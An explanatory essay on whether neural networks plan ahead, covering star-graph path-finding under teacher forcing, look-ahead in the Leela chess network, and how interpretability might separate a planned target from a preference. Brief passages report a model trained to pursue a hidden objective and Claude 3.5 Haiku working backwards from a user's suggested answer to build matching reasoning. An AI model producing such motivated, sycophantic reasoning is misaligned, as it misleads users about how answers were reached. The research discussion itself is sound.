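The gradient from a later token trains the model to prepare for that token only while it is hard to predict. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task in which teacher forcing makes most of the later tokens easy to predict without planning. Teacher forcing is the standard practice of giving a model the correct previous tokens during training instead of its own predictions.

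The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Suppose two arms leave node 5: 5 → 8 → 3 → 9 and 5 → 2 → 7 → 4. The prompt lists the six edges in random order and names 5 as the start and 4 as the goal. The correct answer is "5 2 7 4". The simplest way to find it is to trace back from the goal, from 4 to 7 to 2 to 5, and then write the path in reverse. But under teacher forcing, the model faces three problems.

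| Answer so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Trace back from 4 |
| 5 2 | 7 | Find the edge that leaves 2 |
| 5 2 7 | 4 | Find the edge that leaves 7 |

The model needs the goal only to predict the first node. It soon learns to follow edges, and once it predicts 7 and 4 correctly, predicting them no longer helps it learn to trace back from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. The model must now learn the whole backward search from one token, the first node, and its prediction of that token will be wrong unless every step of the search is right. If there are C possible operations at each of l steps, it may have to search through Cˡ combinations, which is 100,000 for ten operations and five steps.

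The researchers trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba (which is not a transformer) on 200,000 graphs per experiment. On new graphs of the same shape, all three chose the correct path about as often as random guessing would, 49% of the time with two arms and 19 to 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training GPT-2 Large on the first node alone also failed. So the first node is hard to learn even without the cheat, and the cheat removes the help that learning to predict the other nodes could have given.

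The same models solved nearly all the graphs when they had to write the path backwards, from goal to start. GPT-2 Large also learned to write the path from start to goal when the researchers replaced the correct answer tokens in its input with a meaningless symbol, so that it had to predict every node from the prompt alone. It solved 98% of ten-armed graphs with paths of length 5, but none with two arms and paths of length 20. During training, it learned to predict the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backwards from the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan think that such a model must store the whole path internally before it writes the first node.

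Similarly, a model can learn to complete couplets without planning the rhyme. When it trains on the carrot couplet, the text before "rabbit" includes both "grab it" and "like a starving", so it can learn to predict "rabbit" without having prepared the word. Guessing the rhyme early then has only the smaller benefit of helping the model predict words such as "like a". This may be why most open models retrieve the rhyme late. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) makes a related argument about a task in which a model names two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but under teacher forcing the model can learn to predict the second sibling from the first. It is still a conjecture that this happens in ordinary writing, as Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge about their own example of plot twists in stories.

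### Training on more than the next token

Later studies confirm the failure on star graphs but show its limits. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level accuracy. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund found that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in some settings. In path-finding experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, models with ordinary next-token training carried information about later nodes.

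*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares next-token training with training to predict several tokens at once. Multi-token training solved the star graph. On a binary tree, where the nodes already written don't reveal the next one, next-token training began to work, but multi-token training still did better. The cheat therefore explains much of next-token training's failure on the star graph, but not all of the difference between the two methods.

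Another solution is to change the training data but keep the training method. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later node into the training text as a subgoal, before the path. Models could then solve longer star graphs, in some cases with subgoals they generated themselves. But these plans appear in the output, so the result doesn't show that the models also plan internally.

It is unclear how much these methods help on ordinary text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) finds that several multi-token objectives make next-token prediction consistently worse. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to predict the order of upcoming tokens and got better results on most tasks. It used general benchmarks, so the gains may not come from better planning. *Thinking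 into the Future* (2026) trains models to take several internal steps ahead before they answer. This helped on planning puzzles, but adding the method to a pretrained model with a billion parameters brought modest gains at best.

### Scale, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Planning for an article or a verb increases with size in Qwen-3, and the myopia gap increases with size in Pythia, but neither result shows why. A small model may still have easier ways to reduce its loss, such as learning common phrases, and may benefit from preparing for later words only after it has exhausted them. A direct test would be to train myopic and ordinary models from scratch at several sizes and give both the "an accountant" task. If the myopic models planned equally well, pre-caching could not be the cause. Wu and colleagues and Rofin and colleagues used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters,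 much smaller than those in which Ma and Rui found large differences at the line break.

Planning doesn't seem to require instruction tuning, since Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma's rhymes at the line break without it. Instruction tuning may strengthen existing planning, though, as Nainani and colleagues suggest for code.

Reinforcement learning may not be more likely than next-token training to produce planning. It does prevent the model from relying on correct tokens that someone else has supplied, because the model writes whole answers and training reinforces those that score well. But on the star graph, if a model already follows edges perfectly, the reward for a complete path depends only on whether the first node was right. Ordinary training already provides that information, and GPT-2 Large couldn't learn the first node from it. Reinforcement learning could more easily strengthen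 a plan that the model already makes some of the time than create a new one.

The available studies don't settle this, because they examine the quality of answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning theoretically, on path-finding. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) tracks accuracy and answer length as a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learns to solve school maths problems. A model could improve on both tasks by writing out more of its reasoning, without changing its internal planning.

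Reinforcement learning may matter more for which targets a model chooses. In next-token training, the best target is whatever word the writer probably had in mind, which varies from text to text. A reward can apply the same standard to thousands of prompts, so it could teach a model to favour one kind of target throughout, which would amount to a preference.

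## Does the chess network Leela consider future moves?

In many difficult positions that it solves, the chess network Leela chooses its current move using information about the move it would make on its next turn. It is less clear whether it gets this information by calculating move by move or by recognising familiar combinations of moves. There is little evidence so far that it searches, which would mean comparing where several lines of play lead.

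Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine. In matches, it combines a neural network with a search program that tries out many sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search program. This network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen inside the network. A version that plays without search has reached a Lichess rating above 2600, far above those of most amateurs.

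The policy network is a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters, a little smaller than the GPT-2 that Wu and colleagues trained. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so each square has its own residual stream, and every square can attend to every other. It scores a move using only the final vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves at the squares involved, so they looked for it there. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a design of this kind now used in Leela and lists square-by-square analysis as one of the design's advantages.

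The network learned to match the results of searches run with an earlier network. Its training therefore rewarded answers that normally take search to find, but a large stock of patterns might produce many of the same answers, so playing strength doesn't settle whether the network considers future moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer Leela network, without external search, solves 97% of puzzles with a checkmate in two and 71% of those with a checkmate in five.

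### Patterns, look-ahead and search

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White can win only by moving a knight to g6 (the letter is the column and the number is the row). Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. The best sequence of moves for both players is called the principal variation. A "move" here means one player's turn, so White makes the first and third moves and Black makes the second.

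A network could find the knight move by pattern recognition. It might have learned that giving up a knight tends to win when the pieces around the king stand in a certain way, without representing anything that happens afterwards. With look-ahead, it would represent the rook's arrival on h4, and this would raise the score of the knight move. With search, it would also consider other first moves, other replies and other follow-ups, and compare the results. In its simplest form, a search three moves deep gives a first move a the value

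$$V(a) = \min_{b}\,\max_{c}\; v(a,b,c)$$

where b stands for the opponent's possible replies, c for the player's possible follow-ups, and v rates the position at the end. The player assumes the reply that is worst for them and then the follow-up that is best, and picks the first move with the highest value. Look-ahead needs only one sequence of a, b and c.

Look-ahead and search both differ somewhat from the kind of planning that researchers looked for in couplets. Leela receives every position as a new input, so it doesn't store the rook move until White's next turn. The future move only affects which move Leela chooses now, much as "accountant" affects the choice of "an".

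### The square where the rook will land

Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They kept those that Leela solved but a much weaker network (convolutional, with 390,000 parameters) did not, since simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve these. They also required that the weaker network could easily predict the opponent's reply, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

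Activation patching required a second version of each position, with a small change that altered the correct move. The researchers made these versions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the original move to below 10% but hardly affected the weaker network's output, so that patching would identify computations that Leela performs and the weaker network doesn't.

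They ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1−p)). In the example, the square with the largest effect in early layers is h6, as expected, because the two positions differ there. In late layers it is g6, also as expected, because the knight lands there and the move's score depends directly on that square. But in the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

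The same order appeared across the whole set of puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest drop in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. These drops averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The comparison is strict because it sets one square chosen in advance against the strongest of 61.

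Leela's choice of the knight move therefore depends on information stored at h4. Patching can't show whether that information represents the rook's arrival or only that h4 is a dangerous square for Black.

### Carrying information back to the first move

When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had the largest effect. This head often attends from the first move's target square to the third move's target square. In 29.8% of puzzles, this attention weight was the largest of the head's 4,096.

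Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In the example, L12H12 would carry information from h4 to g6, where it can raise the knight move's score. The head's depth is consistent with this role, because at around this layer the third move's square loses its influence and the first move's square becomes influential instead. But in most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so the information must usually travel by other routes as well.

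The fact that a rook can reach h4 is useful only when combined with what the rook would do there. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of one kind of piece. By looking at attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. They then blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square, but left the link to the piece's starting square intact. In the example, the rook heads could still connect the rook on d4 with h4, but not h4 with the king.

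This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the tested puzzles, which all had solutions longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

I expect a network that only recognises patterns on the current board would use these links less, because the piece isn't on the square yet. This makes the experiment the strongest of the set. However, the random square is a weak control, since most squares have little to do with the solution. A better control would be another square that the same piece could reach, but where it would achieve nothing.

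Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to find the third move's target square. The probe has the same form as an attention head. Given the first move's target square t₁, it assigns each square y the probability

$$\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

where h is the residual stream at a square, and U, V and c are learned. On puzzles it hadn't seen in training, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12. On a copy of Leela with random weights, the accuracy was 15%.

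This baseline shows that the probe can't solve the puzzles by itself from a barely processed board. But the probe may still be predicting the third move from facts about the present board, such as which squares each side attacks. A probe on the weaker network, which has also learned about chess but doesn't find these solutions, would be a stricter baseline.

Jenner and colleagues had slightly retrained Leela to ignore earlier positions in the game. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the tests on the original network with 23,601 solved puzzles and got similar results, including a probe accuracy of 90%. They saw the same signs of look-ahead in positions where Leela finds the solution in its middle layers but plays a different move.

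### Solved puzzles, sacrifices and the missing reply

Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solved. This was reasonable, because when Leela plays a wrong move, nobody knows which line to look for inside it. But the results can't show how often look-ahead determines Leela's move in ordinary play, and the researchers don't claim that it does so in every position. They also used only altered positions in which Leela reacted to the change, so the experiments don't measure how often it would have overlooked one.

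The selection also favoured sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece to gain something later. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing L12H12's link from the third move to the first had less effect than zeroing its other weights. Part of what looks like general look-ahead may be a specialised method for sacrifices.

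Patching the target square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, even when it differed from the first move's target square. This is puzzling because a player who calculates move by move has to know the reply before choosing the follow-up. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that the patch may remove the opponent's best reply, which would give Leela no reason to abandon its first move.

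The second explanation follows from the formula for search, since removing the worst reply can only raise the minimum. Researchers could test it on positions where the alteration gives the opponent a better reply. If the explanation is correct, patching the square of that new reply should make the first move less likely.

Lin and colleagues found a way a network might take the opponent's replies into account without representing them as moves. They studied BT4, the newer Leela network, using transcoders and a similar method for attention. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing on h7 if no black piece can recapture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the probability of the checkmating move fell from 29% to 9%. The feature describes the present board, but it also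 carries information about what the opponent could do next. This was a single position with a checkmate in one, so it doesn't show that Leela handles replies in longer lines the same way.

### Five and seven moves ahead

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to later moves and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. He labelled the knight puzzle 112 because its first two moves land on one square and its third on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

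L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles and much less important for the others. No head stood out in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in longer lines that didn't end in checkmate.

The effect of patching the fifth move's target square again depended on the type of puzzle. It was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures on the player's square twice in a row, but there was hardly any in 11233 puzzles. For the seventh move, the effects were small, and in the type of puzzle that Cruz probed, the probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead, with the seventh near its limit, but the evidence is far stronger for the third move than for the seventh.

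The probe could also find the opponent's second and fourth moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect in any type of puzzle. Leela may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect, or it may not use it at all.

These findings can support either the view that Leela calculates future moves or the view that it recognises patterns. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3 or moves 3 to 5, and in some puzzles it carries information from the fifth move directly to the first. A network that had memorised each combination separately would not need this shared mechanism. But a particular shape, a capture followed by a move elsewhere, triggers the mechanism, which works best when checkmate is near. A general method of calculating moves shouldn't depend so much on whether the opponent happens to capture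 on the same square. There are also exceptions to the rule. In 12334 puzzles, L12H12 carries information from the third move, where Cruz expected the fifth.

Cruz acknowledges that his results can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, though the two may be compatible. Leela could recognise that a position resembles a known kind of sacrifice, then use its rook or knight heads to check whether the follow-up works on this board. That would still be look-ahead, because a representation of a future move would affect the present choice, but it would work only where a familiar pattern had suggested the line. The patching and blocking experiments are hard to explain by patterns with no information about later moves, but much easier to explain if the patterns include the follow-up.

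To test whether Leela calculates or relies on stored patterns, researchers could construct positions in which a familiar sacrifice fails because of a distant piece, and others in which an unfamiliar sequence wins. The results would favour calculation if Leela's success depended mainly on the length of the line, and stored patterns if it depended mainly on how common the combination is in Leela's training games.

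### Two candidate lines

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and, after either move, gave a high probability to one reply and one follow-up. He excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of the two lines to land on four different squares. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 met these conditions.

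He then patched in activations from altered positions in which both first moves were bad. Patching the square of line B's first move made line A's first move more likely, and vice versa. Patching the square of line B's third move often did too, so damaging information about how one line continues can shift Leela's choice to the other.

This result is some evidence that Leela represents two continuations at once. But the shift towards the other line doesn't require Leela to compare them, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. If s is the score of each move before Leela turns the scores into probabilities, the log odds of move A are

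$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}=s_A-\log\sum_{m\neq A}e^{s_m}$$

When B is the only serious rival, A's log odds are roughly A's score minus B's score. Lowering B's score by 0.5 then raises A's log odds by 0.5, even if nothing Leela has computed about A changes. Leela may compare the moves only in this last step, as any network that scores moves separately would.

The attention patterns also suggest that Leela keeps the lines largely separate. In these puzzles, attention head L12H12 moved information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between the lines. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4, which they call parallel reasoning. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they identified the 100 features that most influenced it. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by 8% when the moves had similar probabilities. Suppressing a feature also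 affected later features for the same move more than those for the other move.

Cruz's patching results come from small samples, four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles. In about half to two thirds of the puzzles, the two first moves were not equally likely to begin with. He also built a few positions by hand in which two different first moves lead to checkmate. In these positions, L12H12 connected the third move of one line with the first move of the other. Such links could help Leela compare the lines, but they could also mean that it mixes up which follow-up belongs to which first move. In some of these positions, Leela chose neither of these moves.

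Search involves generating several lines and scoring each one, and the two-line result is partial evidence that Leela does this. It has not yet been shown that the scores depend on later choices, as in the formula with the minimum and the maximum. If Leela is searching and the opponent has one harmless reply and one that refutes the first move, the refutation should determine the first move's score. If the player has two winning follow-ups, damaging one should hardly change the score, because the other still wins. In a network that simply adds up favourable signs, losing either follow-up would lower the score.

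Cruz found ten puzzles with two possible checkmates on the third move. In the puzzle where L12H12 had the largest effect, both checkmates added support for the first move. This looks more like adding up evidence for a move than choosing the better of two options, but one puzzle isn't enough to tell. Cruz also didn't test what happens when only one checkmate is removed.

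## How can a planned target be told apart from the preference that selected it?

Replacing a planned target shows that researchers can redirect a network, but not why it chose the original target. To find a preference, they have to change whatever ranks the possible targets and check whether the network's choices in many other situations shift as predicted. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets don't include such a test.

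Suppose the input x is the first line of a couplet. It brings up a set of candidate words C(x), something in the network gives each candidate t a score S, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the target:

$$t^{*}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{t\in C(x)} S(t,x)$$

The network then chooses its next steps to suit the target t*. A preference would be a part of S that stays the same across inputs. Leela's last layer gives every legal move an explicit score. A language model may not score planned words at all, and if it does, the scoring happens internally.

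### Three ways to arrive at "rabbit"

The network could have a shared score, a single quantity that affects the choice of target in many situations. For example, this quantity could be how much a word's meaning counts relative to its sound.

The model could instead have learned separate rules, one leading from a carrot to "rabbit" and another from moonlight to "night", with no quantity common to both. Its choices might still look consistent, because the people who wrote the training text had consistent tastes.

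The model may also have no choice to make if the input leaves only one serious candidate, as in the accountant sentence that Hanna and Ameisen used.

Real networks may mix general pathways with separate hard-wired habits. Lindsey and colleagues found both pushing towards the same answer in a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. Suppose a model scores each candidate by how well it rhymes with "grab it" and how well it fits a line about a carrot:

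$$S(t)=\text{rhyme}(t)+w\cdot\text{fit}(t)$$

The weight w is the preference here, because it is the same in every couplet.

| Candidate | Rhyme | Fit | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1 |
| habit | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| green | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At w = 1, the model plans "rabbit". At w = −1, a good fit counts against a word, and "habit" wins.

A second model could, instead of computing scores, store the list "rabbit", "habit", "green" for this couplet and take the first word available. If researchers suppress "rabbit", both models write a line that ends in "habit". If they suppress "habit" as well, both end on "green". If they replace the chosen target with "green", both write towards "green". Removing and replacing targets in this couplet therefore can't reveal which model they have.

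Finding an edit that turns "rabbit" into "habit" doesn't show whether the edit changed the preference or the planned target either. In the scoring model, the edit may have changed w from 1 to −1, but swapping the top two words on the stored list would produce the same output.

The models predict different results only for other couplets. Suppose a first line about a guitar ends on "June", and the candidates are "spoon" (rhyme 2, fit 1) and "song" (rhyme 0, fit 3). With w as the weight on fit, "spoon" wins by 2.5 to 1.5 at w = 0.5, and "song" wins by 6 to 4 at w = 2. In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" wins at both settings. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 should therefore change the guitar couplet but not the carrot couplet, and the scores let us predict this beforehand. In the list model, editing the carrot list doesn't change the guitar list. An imprecise edit might disturb both, but it is unlikely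 to produce the predicted pattern over dozens of couplets.

### What to change and what to watch

The example suggests three interventions.

| Intervention | Shared score | Separate rules | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the target once | Later targets stay the same | Later targets stay the same | Later targets stay the same |
| Change the supposed preference | Targets change in many contexts, as the scores predict | Targets change only where the edited rule applies | Targets change only if the edit alters how the model represents the input |
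| Block the target | The word with the next-highest score replaces it | The next word on that list replaces it | No replacement is ready |

Replacing the target gives the same result in every column, but it still helps check what the researchers have edited. Suppose they insert "green" in one couplet, then switch the edit off and ask for another couplet in the same conversation. If the model goes back to words that rhyme and fit, they changed one target without changing how the model selects targets. If it stays with "green", the edit may have reached whatever ranks the words, or the model may be continuing a text in which "green" has already appeared.

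Blocking the planned target shows whether the model had alternatives. Across many poems, the replacements also show how the model ranks words, though a large enough set of stored lists could produce any ranking.

Changing the supposed preference is the most informative test, but it is easy to change something else by mistake. In the example, lowering the fit of "rabbit" from 3 to 0 also lets "habit" win, by 3 to 2, even though w hasn't changed. The model still scores words higher for fitting, but it no longer connects rabbits with carrots. Similarly, if someone wrongly told the person on her way to lunch that the noodle bar had raised its prices, she would skip it because her belief had changed, even though she still wanted the cheapest lunch.

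Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*) make this distinction between descriptive and evaluative representations. Ice cream can be represented as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. They looked for a direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations that predicts which of two tasks the model will choose. They counted the direction as evaluative only if it also responded to changes in the model's evaluation of a task, and steering along it changed the model's choice. When they added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the model chose the steered task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the steering.

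This is strong evidence that the direction affects the choice. But in the invented example, steering along it corresponds to adding points to "habit" and subtracting them from "rabbit", without changing w. The outputs of many separate rules could lie along the same direction, and steering would work just as well. To find something like w, researchers would have to change how much one property of a task, such as its difficulty, counts toward the choice, and predict which choices flip.

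Apparent differences in how a preference works across contexts may also be misleading. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steering Qwen3-4B's choice of word order in phrases such as "men and women". In Turkish, where the model preferred the reverse order, steering weakened that preference. In Japanese and Chinese, steering had little visible effect because the model already put men first almost every time. Steering mainly changed how strongly the model favoured its existing order in each language, rather than imposing one order on all of them.

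That could mean each language has its own rule, but a uniform push would also change probabilities unevenly. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 99.9% only to 99.96%. It would be better to compare log odds, or use cases where the candidates start out almost equally likely.

### The carrot couplet as evidence of a preference

When Lindsey and colleagues blocked "rabbit", the model already had "habit" available as a replacement, which rules out the no-choice account for this couplet. Either a shared score or a stored list would produce the same switch.

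Suppressing the rhyme sound comes closer to editing a preference. According to TIME, the line then ended with "jaguar". If suppression only removed rhyme from the invented score, "rabbit" would still score highest, because it best fits a line about a carrot. The suppression may also have penalized words that sound like "grab it", which is plausible because Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features below zero to get an effect. Or the sound features may be what makes "rabbit" a candidate at all. The attribution graph supports this second explanation, since the sound features activate the word features. Rhyme would then determine which words enter C(x), and something else would rank them.

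On either reading, the constraint and the target are separate, and the "green" experiment hints at when the model applies the constraint. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the new line as sensible but no longer rhyming. If the model checked its target against the rhyme later, we would expect it to reject "green", or at least to look for a rhyme at the end of the line. It apparently did neither, which suggests that it applies the rhyme constraint before it sets the target and doesn't check again.

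But the steering may have been strong enough to swamp a later check. *Why Steering Works* (2026) warns that pushing a model towards a concept can make its output incoherent or lead it to violate its instructions, and losing the rhyme would be a violation of this kind. It proposes measuring the push and the damage separately. For two matched completions, one with the concept (A₊) and one without it (A₋), the two measures are based on

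$$\log\frac{P(A_+)}{P(A_-)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A_+)+P(A_-)$$

The ratio shows how strongly the model favours the concept. The paper calls this preference, though it is closer to a tendency towards one target than to a preference that holds across situations. The sum shows whether the model can still do the task. If steering towards "green" raised the ratio but made both lines very unlikely, the missing rhyme would be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

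Another way to detect a late check is to inject pairs of words, only one of which rhymes, that otherwise fit a poem equally badly. If the rhyming word took over at a lower steering strength, the model would still be enforcing the rhyme after the target was set. If both took over at the same strength, the "green" result would be easier to trust.

The test on 25 other poems covered many contexts, but the experimenters chose the target in each poem, so the test can't show what makes Haiku prefer one target to another.

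None of the interventions shows why the model rhymes at all. The prompt was headed "A rhyming couplet:", so the model may have been following the request. It may also rhyme because couplets in the training text rhyme, or because it favours rhyme in any verse. Researchers could start by varying the heading. If the model still rhymed when asked for free verse, the request couldn't be the reason. They would then need to find what triggers the search for a rhyme, strengthen and weaken it, and see whether rhyming also changes in limericks and song lyrics.

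Lindsey and colleagues ran into the same gap in an arithmetic experiment. The user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and claimed to have got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning arrived at the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, it got 8 whatever the user suggested. The researchers knew the target, where it came from and how it shaped the steps, but not why the model used the hint. They suspect that features related to sycophancy are involved, but their method freezes attention patterns and so can't show the link.

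### Many preferences fit the same choices

Even a complete record of a network's choices does not fully determine its preferences. This problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. The reward function assigns a numerical value to each outcome.

In the invented example, the model's choice of "rabbit" shows only that w is above 0. A weight of 0.1 fits as well as a weight of 100. If the model then chooses "spoon" in the guitar couplet, w must also be below 1. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that the same narrowing works for agents in general. Each environment in which someone observes an optimal agent rules out some reward functions, and an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a few.

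An agent's choices always leave some ambiguity about its rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh regard this as harmless. An agent that values everything equally is a more awkward case, because it could do anything, including exactly what the experimenter saw.

Other results also support testing in several contexts. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour in a single task. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which observing two agents with the same reward function is enough to determine that function up to a constant. The agents must either act in environments with different dynamics or discount the future at different rates.

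These results assume that the agent chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into a policy π, the rule for what to do in each situation:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any policy and any reward function R, some planner maps R to that policy. The planner could ignore R and contain the whole policy, like a set of stored lists. Or R could assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also leaves the policy unchanged. A model that minimizes −rhyme − w·fit writes the same poems as one that maximizes rhyme + w·fit, for every possible couplet.

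Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, because these odd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rewards or planners that can't come from the observations alone.

Their argument concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, but interpretability researchers can also change parts of a network. If a single edit shifts choices across many couplets as a change in w would, then the division into scores and weight describes something in the network and is not just a convenient summary. Some ambiguity remains, because someone could still relabel the edited network with all the signs reversed.

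How much this matters depends on what one wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a condition for when ambiguity is harmless. If f is the kind of data available and g is what one wants to compute from the reward function, the data are sufficient when

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

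The data can answer a question only if all the reward functions it can't separate give the same answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise notes that identifying a unique reward function is often unnecessary. The sign reversal makes no difference when predicting the poems of a model that won't change, but it matters if further training makes the model a better planner. If the model is maximising rhyme and fit, its poems should improve. On the reversed account, the model prefers bad poems and writes good ones only because it plans against its own preferences, so a better planner would write the worst poems it could. Hardly anyone would believe the reversed account, but rejecting it relies on an assumption about planners.

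### Instrumental and final goals

A goal is instrumental if an agent pursues it for the sake of something else, and final if the agent pursues it for its own sake. "Rabbit" is presumably an instrumental goal, since it finishes a rhyming line. Rhyming may be instrumental too, if the model does it only to satisfy the request. So even if the model does prefer rhymes, we could infer little from that preference about what it would do when rhyming no longer satisfied the request.

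The obvious test is to remove the purpose and see whether the behaviour continues. Suppose an agent picks up a key and goes through a door. If it still collects keys when there are no doors, it seems to value keys for their own sake.

This catches ordinary cases, but a cleverly constructed reward function can escape it. Skalse and colleagues discuss potential shaping, which changes a reward function without changing the best way to act:

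$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and Φ can be any function of the state that is zero in states where the task ends.

Suppose R₁ gives 1 for going through the door and nothing for the key, with γ at 0.9. Let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. R₂ then gives 0.9 for picking up the key, nothing for going through the door, and −0.1 for every step spent holding the key. An agent with either reward function fetches the key and goes straight through the door. Removing the door doesn't separate them, because under R₂ the cost of holding the key forever cancels the reward for picking it up. (Amin and Singh avoid this ambiguity by attaching rewards only to states.)

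So the same behaviour can come from a reward for the door or a reward for the key, and we can predict it without knowing which. But if a network's activations rise at the key, researchers can't conclude that the agent ultimately values the key.

### Preferences that exist only as dispositions

There may be no separate preference to find. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes a related dispute among economists about people. Behaviourists hold that to attribute a preference to someone is only to redescribe how they are disposed to behave, while mentalists hold that a preference is a real state in addition to the behaviour. *Preferences* (2019) rejects both views and argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causes, much as salt and sugar are both soluble but dissolve by different processes.

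On this view, the list model has a preference if its lists put fitting words first in nearly every couplet, even though it has no w. This is a reasonable use of "preference", and it fits what we know about training, which rewards the right word in each context and doesn't require the network to keep its rankings in one place. A compact score may be easier to reuse in unfamiliar contexts, but a large model has room for many associations.

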